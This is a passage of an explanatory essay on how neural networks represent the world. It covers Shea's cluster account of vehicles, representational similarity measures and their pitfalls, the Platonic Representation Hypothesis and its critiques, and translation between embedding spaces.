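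This proposal concerns the right relation, since it connects the network with the world, but it is hard to specify which structure in the world the network has to resemble. The hidden layers of the colour networks matched the measurements of light poorly, with a correlation of about 0.23. They presumably matched the five colour categories much better, because they had learned to produce them. So the resemblance is weak if the task domain is light, but strong if it is the way English speakers group colours. We can only decide which domain to consider from the task, and the people who trained the networks chose the task.

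### Clusters as vehicles

Shea thought both sides had been unclear about the vehicles. Many researchers assumed that each hidden unit stands for some complicated feature of the inputs, and that a pattern of activity stands for a mixture of these features. On that assumption, adding a unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer, so networks with different numbers of units could hardly share any content.

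In his thesis and then in the article *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea proposed a different way to pick out the vehicles. The thesis identifies them as clusters in activation space. After training, the patterns that different inputs produce in a hidden layer often fall into groups, with patterns closer together within a group than between groups. Each group is a vehicle, and two patterns in the same group are, at least for many purposes, instances of the same vehicle.

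One example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s to pronounce English text. Its task was to find the right speech sound for each letter, but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. Shea interprets this separation as a useful step toward finding the right sound.

Shea chooses clusters because nearby patterns have similar effects. The weights between two layers stay fixed after training, so two nearly identical patterns in one layer give the next layer nearly identical inputs. The weights can also bring distant patterns together in the next layer, but only closeness ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are. Later in the thesis, he allows that the same distance may matter more in one region of the space than in another, and suggests adjusting cluster boundaries accordingly.

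Clusters help to explain how a network can respond correctly to inputs that were not in its training set. Suppose a new sample produces a pattern inside an existing cluster, and the network then gives the right answer. This could happen by luck once, but if it keeps happening, the new samples probably share some relevant property with the old ones in that cluster. On Shea's account, a cluster represents the property that meets three conditions:

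- The training samples in the cluster have it in common.
- It distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters.
- It is causally or constitutively relevant to whether the samples have the properties that the outputs represent.

A cluster can therefore misrepresent its input. If a consonant produces a pattern in the vowel cluster, the network has represented it as a vowel and will usually produce the wrong sound.

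Networks can also fail by picking up the wrong property. In a well-known story, researchers trained a network to recognise photographs that contained camouflaged tanks. It did well on the original photographs and very badly on new ones. The tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the difference in light. (The researchers never published the work, so this is an illustration rather than good evidence.)

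Shea uses clusters to answer Fodor and Lepore's point about dimensions. A network with three hidden units and a network with ten can sort the same inputs into the same clusters, and these clusters can then have the same contents because the same properties unite the samples in each. Laakso and Cottrell's results suggest that this sometimes happens. But networks can share content without a high correlation between their distances. Two networks might both have a cluster for vowels and a cluster for each type of consonant, yet place these clusters at quite different distances from one another. The correlation would then be low, although the clusters would represent the same things.

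This makes the theory much less structural than Churchland's, in which moving a point relative to its neighbours changes its content. Here, distances between points determine which patterns belong to the same vehicle, but the distance between two clusters is not part of what either represents. In the terms of Shea's later work, the clusters are structural representations only if the network also uses the relations between them.

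Shea's proposal has the advantage of implying that an untrained network represents nothing. If single units were the vehicles of content, a network with random weights would already have contents, because some odd collection of inputs will activate each unit. Shea's vehicles are clusters, and clusters that explain the network's success appear only with training.

The proposal, however, assumes that a network's outputs already have content. A hidden cluster gets its content partly from its role in producing the outputs, and the outputs of the colour networks stand for red, yellow and the other colours because Laakso and Cottrell decided that they would. Shea accepts this for networks that people train. For animals, he suggests that purposes shaped by natural selection could replace the modeller's intentions, an early form of the idea behind task functions.

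## How is structural correspondence measured in neural networks?

Laakso and Cottrell compared networks by correlating the distances between their activation patterns. In 2008, ten years after their first results, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced a similar method for neuroscience, called representational similarity analysis. The researcher records a system's activity for a set of inputs, makes a table of the distances between every pair of activity patterns, and correlates it with a second table. The second table can come from a network, as in Laakso and Cottrell's work, but also from a brain region, people's judgements of similarity, or the things the inputs stand for.

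*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of distances as a record of which distinctions a system emphasises and which it de-emphasises. The researcher chooses how to measure distance and which correlation to use, and either choice can change the result.

The second four-towns device, with the inner values 2, 3, 4 and 9, gives a small example.

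| Pair of towns | Distance by road (km) | Distance between inner values |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 1 |
| B and C | 20 | 1 |
| A and C | 30 | 2 |
| C and D | 30 | 5 |
| B and D | 50 | 6 |
| A and D | 60 | 7 |

The linear correlation between the two columns of distances is about 0.92. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is about 0.97. Both are high, although the device puts C much too close to A. If we swap the values for A and B, the device no longer has the towns in the right order, but the rank correlation is still 0.78. A high score therefore means that most of the larger differences agree, but we can't tell from it which relations the device has preserved, or whether those relations matter for a task.

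### Which arrangements count as the same?

Several other measures are in common use. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, starts from inner products rather than distances. To find the inner product of two activation vectors, we multiply them unit by unit and add the results. Before doing this, we subtract each unit's average activation from all its activations. If Kᵢⱼ is the inner product for inputs i and j in one system, and Lᵢⱼ is the inner product for the same inputs in the other, then

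CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance is the leftover mismatch that Cutzu and Edelman measured for their animal shapes. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors for input i in the two systems, and R is any rotation or reflection, then

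Procrustes distance = the smallest value, over all R, of √(Σ |Rxᵢ − yᵢ|²).

Researchers often centre both arrangements and scale them to the same overall size first.

Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close together. For each input i, we list its k nearest neighbours in each system and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k).

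*RL's Razor* (2025) describes one hybrid measure, which restricts the sums in CKA to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both systems.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose we change the device's value for town D from 9 to 100. The table compares both versions with the road. (B's value is equally close to those of A and C, and the overlap scores count A as its neighbour.)

| Measure | Values 2, 3, 4, 9 | Values 2, 3, 4, 100 | Changes that leave the score the same |
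|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.97 | 0.97 | Any that keep the distances in the same order |
| Linear correlation of distances | 0.92 | 0.79 | Shifting, turning, flipping or resizing the whole arrangement, or adding the same amount to every distance |
| CKA | 0.95 | 0.79 | Shifting, turning, flipping or resizing the whole arrangement |
| Procrustes distance (0 is perfect) | 0.23 | 0.47 | The same as for CKA, if we centre and resize first |
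| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 1 | Any that keep each input's nearest neighbour |

Moving D far away makes no difference on two of these measures but clearly worsens the match on the others. Which of them is right depends on whether the size of the gap matters, and that can't be decided from the numbers. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, note more generally that choosing which changes to ignore involves assumptions about which changes preserve meaningful content.

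All the measures in the table are sensitive to changes that stretch some directions in activation space much more than others. One argument for ignoring such changes is that if we stretch a layer's activations in one direction and shrink the next layer's weights to compensate, the network's output stays exactly the same. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but give two reasons for not ignoring them. First, when a layer has enough units, stretching and skewing can turn almost any arrangement of the inputs into almost any other, so a measure that ignored these changes would give every such layer the same score. Second, activations tend to vary most along the same directions in networks with different starting weights, so the relative amount of variation along each direction seems to carry information. In their experiments, CKA reliably matched corresponding layers of networks with different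 starting weights, while an older measure that ignores stretching did not.

These are good reasons for someone who wants to compare networks, but the first argument raises a problem for a theory of representation. The next layer computes a weighted sum, and if its weights can compensate for distorted distances, the network may not use the distances themselves.

A single score also averages over all inputs, so it can be fairly high even when the correspondence is poor for some of them. Saha and colleagues instead aligned many networks at once and measured how closely their representations of each image matched. The match was closest for typical, uncluttered images and weakest for ambiguous ones.

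### What a probe can and can't show

A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum of activations, that researchers train to read some property off a network. Suppose a layer has four units, one for each town, and only the unit for the current town is active. Its patterns are (1, 0, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0, 0) for B, and so on. A probe can find each town's position on the road perfectly:

position = 0 × unit 1 + 10 × unit 2 + 30 × unit 3 + 60 × unit 4.

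Yet the four patterns are all the same distance apart, about 1.41, so nothing in their arrangement corresponds to the road. The road's structure is in the probe's weights, because the researcher trained the probe on the right answers.

A useful check is to train the probe on some of the towns and test it on the rest. A probe trained on A, B and D could not place C in this layer, because C's unit would never have been active during training. In the two-unit layer described earlier, where the town vectors lay along a straight line, a probe trained on A and B alone could place C and D correctly. This success would show that some direction in the activation space corresponds to position along the road, but distances in the full space may still mostly reflect something else.

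Neuroscientists face the same limits when they train classifiers on brain activity. *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging* (Roskies, 2021) describes an experiment on a region that neuroscientists thought was specialised for faces. A classifier could use activity there to identify which kind of non-face object someone was looking at. The region therefore contained information about those objects, but the experiment did not show that the brain used it to recognise them. A classifier's success also does not show which aspect of the activity it uses, and this may not be the one the experimenter had in mind.

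A table of distances contains more information than the accuracy of one probe. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, it captures the information available to any linear decoder, meaning any probe that uses a weighted sum. In the layer with one unit for each town, for example, the patterns are all equally far apart, so a probe can be fitted to any positions, including wrong ones. This is a reason to be cautious about perfect probe scores, particularly when a layer has many more units than there are items to tell apart.

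### One function, many arrangements

In the earlier two-unit layer, with the vectors (20, 0), (17, 4), (11, 12) and (2, 24), the distances between points are exactly proportional to the distances between towns along the road. Suppose the network outputs each town's position by multiplying the second unit's activation by 2.5, which gives the correct values of 0, 10, 30 and 60. The first unit has no effect on the output, so we can change its activations to 0, 100, 0 and 100 without changing any answer. But the patterns for A and C are now close together, as are those for B and D, and the rank correlation between the pattern distances and the road distances falls from 1 to about 0.26.

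Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the activity of a network's hidden units can vary without changing its output. They studied linear networks with two layers of weights, W₁ from the inputs to the hidden units and W₂ from the hidden units to the outputs, so the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. For any matrix Q with an inverse Q⁻¹, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activity changes, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

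In one example from Braun and colleagues, a network had to place items in a hierarchy. Some sets of weights that did this perfectly produced a table of similarities that reflected the hierarchy. Others that did it perfectly produced hidden patterns for the items that formed the outline of an elephant. As Braun and colleagues moved at random through the possible solutions, the similarity scores between unconstrained networks varied unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same thing.

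They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary training from small weights produced an arrangement that reflected the digit classes. They then adjusted the network until its activations for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its answers on the training set.

Braun and colleagues asked what might push a network towards an arrangement of hidden activations that reflects its task. Resistance to noise in the weights requires such an arrangement, at least in their linear networks, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. The solutions most resistant to weight noise keep both the hidden activations and the output weights small, and the training data then completely determine the similarities among the hidden patterns. Keeping all the weights as small as possible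 also leaves only one possible set of similarities, but it may be a different set. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get less than a perfect similarity score if one is the most resistant to weight noise and the other has the smallest weights.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended this work to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They began with a very small problem called XOR, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training networks with two hidden units produced six different solutions, which fell into two families, and the similarity tables of networks from different families were almost uncorrelated. Here the different arrangements came from ordinary training rather than from a researcher's adjustments. (The two families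 agree on the four XOR inputs but give different outputs for values in between.)

They then considered networks that give the same outputs as each other for every possible input. Such networks can still differ internally because we can add features that don't affect the output, duplicate a hidden unit and split its output weight between the copies, or scale a unit's activation up and its output weight down. For a common type of unit, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, the range of possible similarity scores grows with the number of hidden units until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. If the test uses P inputs, and P is at most one more than the number of input units, then in general a wide enough version of the network can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference table. This requires at most P(P −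 1)/2 − 1 extra hidden units, or 4,949 for a test with 100 images.

This result also concerns networks that could exist, and keeping the weights small greatly reduces how much their similarity tables can vary. Theiss and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, the networks with the smallest weights all have the same similarity table, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Many training methods favour small weights, which may be why researchers often find sensible arrangements. But a researcher who infers a network's function from its geometry relies on this, and nobody has shown that the conditions hold for a large trained network.

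The extra features resemble the colours of the rat's place cells in Shea's example. They may closely match something in the world, but nothing later in the system responds to them. A similarity score still counts these features, which Shea's condition of causal sensitivity would exclude.

### Similar arrangements, different computations

Similarity scores can also be too high. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about strings of ones and zeros. One question was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs could answer it, and the other was hard. The network answered both perfectly for new strings. In the last layer before the output, the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the answer to the hard one for only about 5%.

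Distances between patterns depend mostly on whatever varies most among them. This network had learned both questions, but it looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. A probe would have found both answers, since the network's own output layer worked like a linear probe. In a further comparison, networks that had learned several hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks that had learned only easier tasks and could not do the hard ones.

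This is partly because networks usually learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a hard feature in several forms that no weighted sum converts into one another, as in the XOR networks, so the patterns for hard features are less similar across networks.

The choice of test inputs can raise a score too. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trained one image-recognition network on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained another on the same photographs, each with one added pixel whose position gave away the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories far apart in the ordinary network's activation space also had pixels far apart in the image. The second network learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. On images that contained the pixel, the two networks' similarity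 score was about as high as the score between two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not match the distances between categories in the ordinary network.

Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys gave a similar result. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

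Dujmović and colleagues placed these pixels deliberately, and such a neat coincidence would be rare. Milder versions are probably common, because natural categories differ in many ways at once. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes, in colour and texture as well as shape. Two systems that use different features could therefore arrange the categories in much the same way. One remedy is to test both systems on images in which the features vary independently. In the pixel experiment, removing the pixel lowered the score.

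These results are compatible with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which argues that representational similarity guarantees similarity of function. That paper defines representational similarity by reconstruction of the input, which depends on the information in a layer and not on how that information is arranged. If two layers are alike in what they let a decoder recover about the whole input, they are also alike in what they offer for any task that depends only on the input. A decoder can identify the town from either the layer with one unit for each town or the layer with the towns in a straight line, although only the second has distances that match the road.

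### What a brain scan measures

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but functional magnetic resonance imaging only estimates brain activity from the oxygen in the blood. Roskies asks what representational similarity analysis can reveal from such data. A scan divides the brain into voxels, blocks a few millimetres across that each contain a very large number of nerve cells. The analysis treats the pattern of values across many voxels as if it were an activation vector.

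Roskies argues that a voxel's value can't be a vehicle because it is a measurement and does nothing in the brain. The real vehicles must be groups of cells whose activity makes the values differ. She calls the voxel patterns "proxy vehicles" because they show researchers where to look for the real ones without identifying them. The structure the analysis finds is therefore a "provisional" representation. It may carry the relevant information, but the scan does not show that later brain processes use it.

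Roskies still thinks the method is informative. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared scans of people with recordings from single cells in monkeys, they found very similar arrangements of animal pictures in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Such different measurements would probably not agree if the arrangement came only from the way a scanner averages over cells. (They could still agree because both species saw the same pictures, a problem that Dujmović and colleagues raise.) Roskies also points out that psychologists accept evidence that is no more direct. In an experiment by Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, the greater the rotation needed to match two drawings, the longer people took to judge whether they showed the same object. Psychologists concluded that people rotate inner representations of the objects, although reaction times don't show which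 cells are the vehicles of those representations.

The comparison is fair as a defence of brain imaging, but it leaves open whether the arrangement is used in either case. Charest and colleagues found that differences between people's brain patterns predict differences in their similarity judgements. This makes it more likely that the brain uses the arrangement, though something else could cause the differences in judgement. For stronger evidence, researchers need to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes as expected, which Roskies notes is much easier in an artificial network than in a human brain.

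## Do neural networks converge on one structure, and is it the structure of the world?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks arrange things more and more alike as they get better at their tasks, even when one is trained only on photographs and another only on text. Two such networks have no inputs in common and usually have different numbers of units. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. The training data stand for the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover more and more of the world outside the cave.

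Huh and colleagues use "model of reality" to mean a representation of how likely each combination of events in the world is to occur. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" both come from the same event. If one network learns the statistics of these events from photographs and another learns them from text, the two should arrange their representations similarly.

### The evidence from vision and language

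Huh and colleagues compared a vision network with a language network using images from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the images to the vision network and the captions to the language network. They then listed each image's nearest neighbours among the images and its caption's nearest neighbours among the captions. Their score is the nearest-neighbour overlap defined earlier.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Language models that matched one particular vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Huh and colleagues also found that, among 78 vision models, those that adapted well to many new tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

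Huh and colleagues explain this convergence partly by the number of tasks. A network that only has to output which of two towns lies further west can space the towns in any way that keeps their order. If it also has to output the distances between them, fewer arrangements work. Each further task rules out more arrangements, and a larger network is more likely to find one of those that remain. But Braun and colleagues showed that networks can differ greatly inside while giving exactly the same outputs, so tasks alone can't guarantee convergence. Huh and colleagues also point out that different senses carry different information, which may limit how far two networks can converge. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

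### How much similarity arises by chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of how researchers calculate them. Some measures give a fairly high score even when the two arrangements are unrelated. For example, the second four-towns device has a CKA of 0.95 with the road. Only one of the 24 ways to pair its four values with the four towns is correct, but the average CKA over all 24 is still 0.33.

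For CKA, this chance level rises with the effective dimension of the two layers, which is roughly the number of directions along which their activations vary substantially. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over random pairings:

chance CKA = √(effective dimension of the first layer × effective dimension of the second) / (number of inputs − 1).

With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 score about 0.10 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 300 score about 0.29. The chance level of neighbour overlap is the number of neighbours divided by one less than the number of inputs. With ten neighbours that is about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

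Depth inflates scores too. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks should match, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, while networks with 24 and 60 layers give 1,440. The highest of 1,440 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 288, even if all the scores are due to chance.

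Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by permutation calibration:

1. Find the highest score over all pairs of layers, using the true pairs of images and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image goes with a random caption, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Set a threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Calculate (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and count any negative result as zero.

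A score of 0.65 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.50, for example, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how closely each measure followed the ranking of the language models by ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
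| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

A version of CKA that depends mainly on small distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks seemed to agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge to shared neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that shared all their distances would also share their neighbours.

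### Neighbours, trees and distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap considers only items that are close together and ignores the exact distances between them. Either difference could explain why the trend in neighbour overlap survived calibration and the trend in CKA largely didn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations with a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances.

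They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other. For the four towns, the tree links A to B, B to C and C to D. The inner values of the second device give the same tree, although they put C in the wrong place. You and colleagues counted the links that two networks' trees share. They also calculated stricter scores, in which a shared link counts for less if its length differs between the two networks. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for half under their loosest setting and almost nothing under the stricter ones.

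After calibration, agreement on both neighbours and trees generally rose with model ability. Both trends flattened when You and colleagues required the lengths to match more closely. They concluded that networks converge much more on which items are related, both locally and across the whole arrangement, than on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues dispute the first part of this. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the example of the four towns it contains no other links. In the vision and language models they studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the evidence from comparing neighbours. In nearly all pairs of models, the trees shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that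 these shared links increased with model size.

The agreement on neighbours is quite coarse. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on much larger sets of images unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. In their own test with ten neighbours, the typical overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, although it rose relative to chance, from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. The larger set tests much finer distinctions, because the ten nearest images are the closest 0.06% of that set, compared with the closest 4% of the smaller one. Two networks might both put dogs with other dogs but disagree about which dogs are most alike. Pairs of language models that differed only in their random seeds kept about the same overlap as the set grew.

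Two networks could also put all the distances in the same order while one stretched the long ones. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen when two idealised networks learn the same relation by different training methods, but they found little sign of it in real vision and language models. Once they had accounted for a simple change of scale, allowing any other stretching that kept the order explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference between networks. The networks seem to differ in which distances are longer, as well as by how much.

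### Can calibration hide a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also question how Gröger and colleagues reached their negative result. The layer that sets the threshold for the highest score may not be the layer that matches best. Suppose a small model has a highest score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.22. A larger model has a highest score of 0.40, but another of its layers, with a very high effective dimension, raises the threshold to 0.30, so its calibrated score is only 0.14. The larger model looks less similar to the vision model, although its best layer may be a better match than any layer in the smaller one.

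They measured how closely CKA with vision models followed size within four families of language model.

| Family | Size (billions of weights) | Correlation before calibration | After calibration of the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score grew faster and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last one, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

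This is a fair criticism of the negative result but not strong evidence for a positive one. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA supplied only three sizes each, too few for a correlation to be statistically significant. The trends also depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing vectors. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA halfway through the network went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. The evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis therefore also depends on choices that nobody has yet justified. None of these language models has more than 30 billion weights, so the tests don't include the most capable models of 2026, for which the hypothesis predicts the most agreement.

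### Similarity without learning

A shuffled baseline shows how similar two networks would look if their inputs were unrelated, but not how much of their similarity comes from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) addresses this by comparing trained language models with untrained ones, whose weights were random, on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions.

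The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, and the trained models only 0.612. These scores are uncalibrated, but the overlap of five nearest neighbours was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435, with chance below 0.01). A network with random weights still tends to give similar activations for similar inputs, like the smooth mappings that Edelman relied on. Two untrained networks given the same texts can therefore have similar representations because both preserve the similarities among the texts.

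Usama and Chang conclude that training makes language models diverge from a common starting point. This seriously weakens the case for treating a high similarity score between two language models as a sign that both have learned about the world. It is less of a problem when comparing images with captions, because the two networks receive different inputs and can't simply carry over the same similarities from them.

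Across all the reasoning problems, the models were more alike on those that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics (0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed at it must work in similar ways, but they have not tested this explanation.

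They also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% expected from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. They infer that the models share information about correctness without using it. But a state can help predict whether a model will succeed without being part of how the model finds the answer, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models use what they have in common.

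The method of training can also decide whether networks agree. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress inputs and reconstruct them. Without any pressure towards small weights, none of the 48 pairs of networks at each size of training set agreed closely on neighbours or distances, however many examples they had seen. With a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. The penalty made the difference here, and more data could not replace it. (Larger image-recognition networks were less dependent on it. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.)

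Comparisons with brains raise similar problems. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies and takes them as support for the Platonic hypothesis, because larger models generally predict brain activity better. But in most of the studies, researchers fitted a weighted sum of a model's activations to the scans, and a larger model has more activations to use in the fit. In one of the studies, researchers compared trained models with untrained models of the same size and design. When they controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

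### Translation without a dictionary

Stronger evidence that networks share a detailed structure comes from translation between embedding models. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two models give the same passage quite different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system called vec2vec that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without being given any pairs of vectors for the same passage.

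They took a million passages for one model and a different million for the other. The system learns to carry vectors from either space into a shared space and from there into the other. Since it has no correct translations to copy, training penalises it in these cases:

- A second network can tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and straight back changes on the way.
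- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back again changes on the way.
- Two vectors become more or less similar to each other in translation.

To test the system, Jha and colleagues translated vectors for new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others. In 6 of the 20 tests, the two embedding models were so alike that untranslated vectors passed almost every time. In the other 14, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while translated ones passed between 82% and 100% of the time.

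This shows that structure can almost completely determine a mapping between two large sets of vehicles. The equally spaced towns in the earlier example left open which end of the road was which, but a million passages evidently form an arrangement too irregular for that ambiguity. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that vision and language models disagree about distances, because Jha and colleagues predict success only for networks trained on the same type of data with the same objective. A learned translation can also correct for differences in distance.

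Jha and colleagues trained the system on questions and Wikipedia passages. It still worked well on tweets for most pairs of models, but much less well on medical records, where for one pair it found the correct vector only 1% of the time. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

The system also had help that a solitary mind or machine would lack. Jha and colleagues knew that both sets of vectors came from English text, and they chose passages of the same kind for each. They could also feed any text to the second model and see which vector it produced. This let them recover information about private emails from vectors alone, by translating those vectors into the second model's space, where they already knew which texts went with which vectors. Structure connected the two sets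 of vectors, and the second model's known inputs connected its vectors to texts. This supports the earlier suggestion that a few causal links can fix what a whole structure stands for, but without such links the translation would leave both sets of vectors uninterpreted.

### From agreement to the world

Agreement between independent sources is often good evidence. If two surveyors who have never met draw the same map of an island, the most likely explanation is that both drew the island accurately. If both copied an older map, their agreement isn't evidence that the map is right. Language models are more like the surveyors who copied, because they usually have similar designs and learn from overlapping text.

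A vision model and a language model are more independent, so their agreement is Huh and colleagues' best evidence. But people write captions and choose what to photograph, so the two networks may agree because they share the categories that people find useful or, as a later section discusses, patterns in text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

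Networks can also agree without being accurate. In Usama and Chang's experiment, pairs of models had a higher CKA when both gave wrong answers (0.959) than when both gave right ones (0.897). Disagreement doesn't show that a network is mistaken, either. A street map and an underground map of the same city have different distances between the same stations, and both can be accurate for the people who use them.

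Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if all capable networks shared one structure, we still would not know what the networks represent. Agreement between networks does not solve the problem that fog raised for the device on the road. If two networks both respond to a horse in poor light as they do to a dog, they agree perfectly, but their states could stand for either dogs or *dog, or horse in poor light*.

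Landau and Keren accept that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but they object to inferring from this that networks converge on the structure of reality itself. They also cite the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that larger models contain more accidental correlations with properties of the world. Those results concerned chance similarity between two networks, so this claim goes beyond them, but the main objection doesn't depend on it.

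They propose starting with tasks instead. Following Shea, they want researchers to identify the vehicles in a network, explain how these contribute to its successes and failures, and trace how later processing uses them. To test whether shared neighbourhoods matter in this way, a researcher could move the activation vector for one animal into the neighbourhood of another and see whether the network's answers about the first animal change to match. This test requires only one network, and the similarity scores used to support the Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses cannot replace it.

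## Which structures have been found in language models, and do the models use them?

Shea holds that a structural correspondence helps determine what a system represents only if later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles. Few studies of language models test this directly. Most show that an arrangement of activations matches something outside the model, and some also change an activation to see whether the output changes.

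If changing an internal state changes a model's output, the state matters, but it need not belong to any larger structure. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a direction in the activation space of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. When researchers amplified this direction, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, and named it when someone asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories. The result does not depend on how the direction is related to other directions.

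### Colour words and names

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that matches how people see colours. They began with a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips, and kept the 18 most common terms. They placed each term at the average position, in CIELAB, of the chips people had given that name. CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

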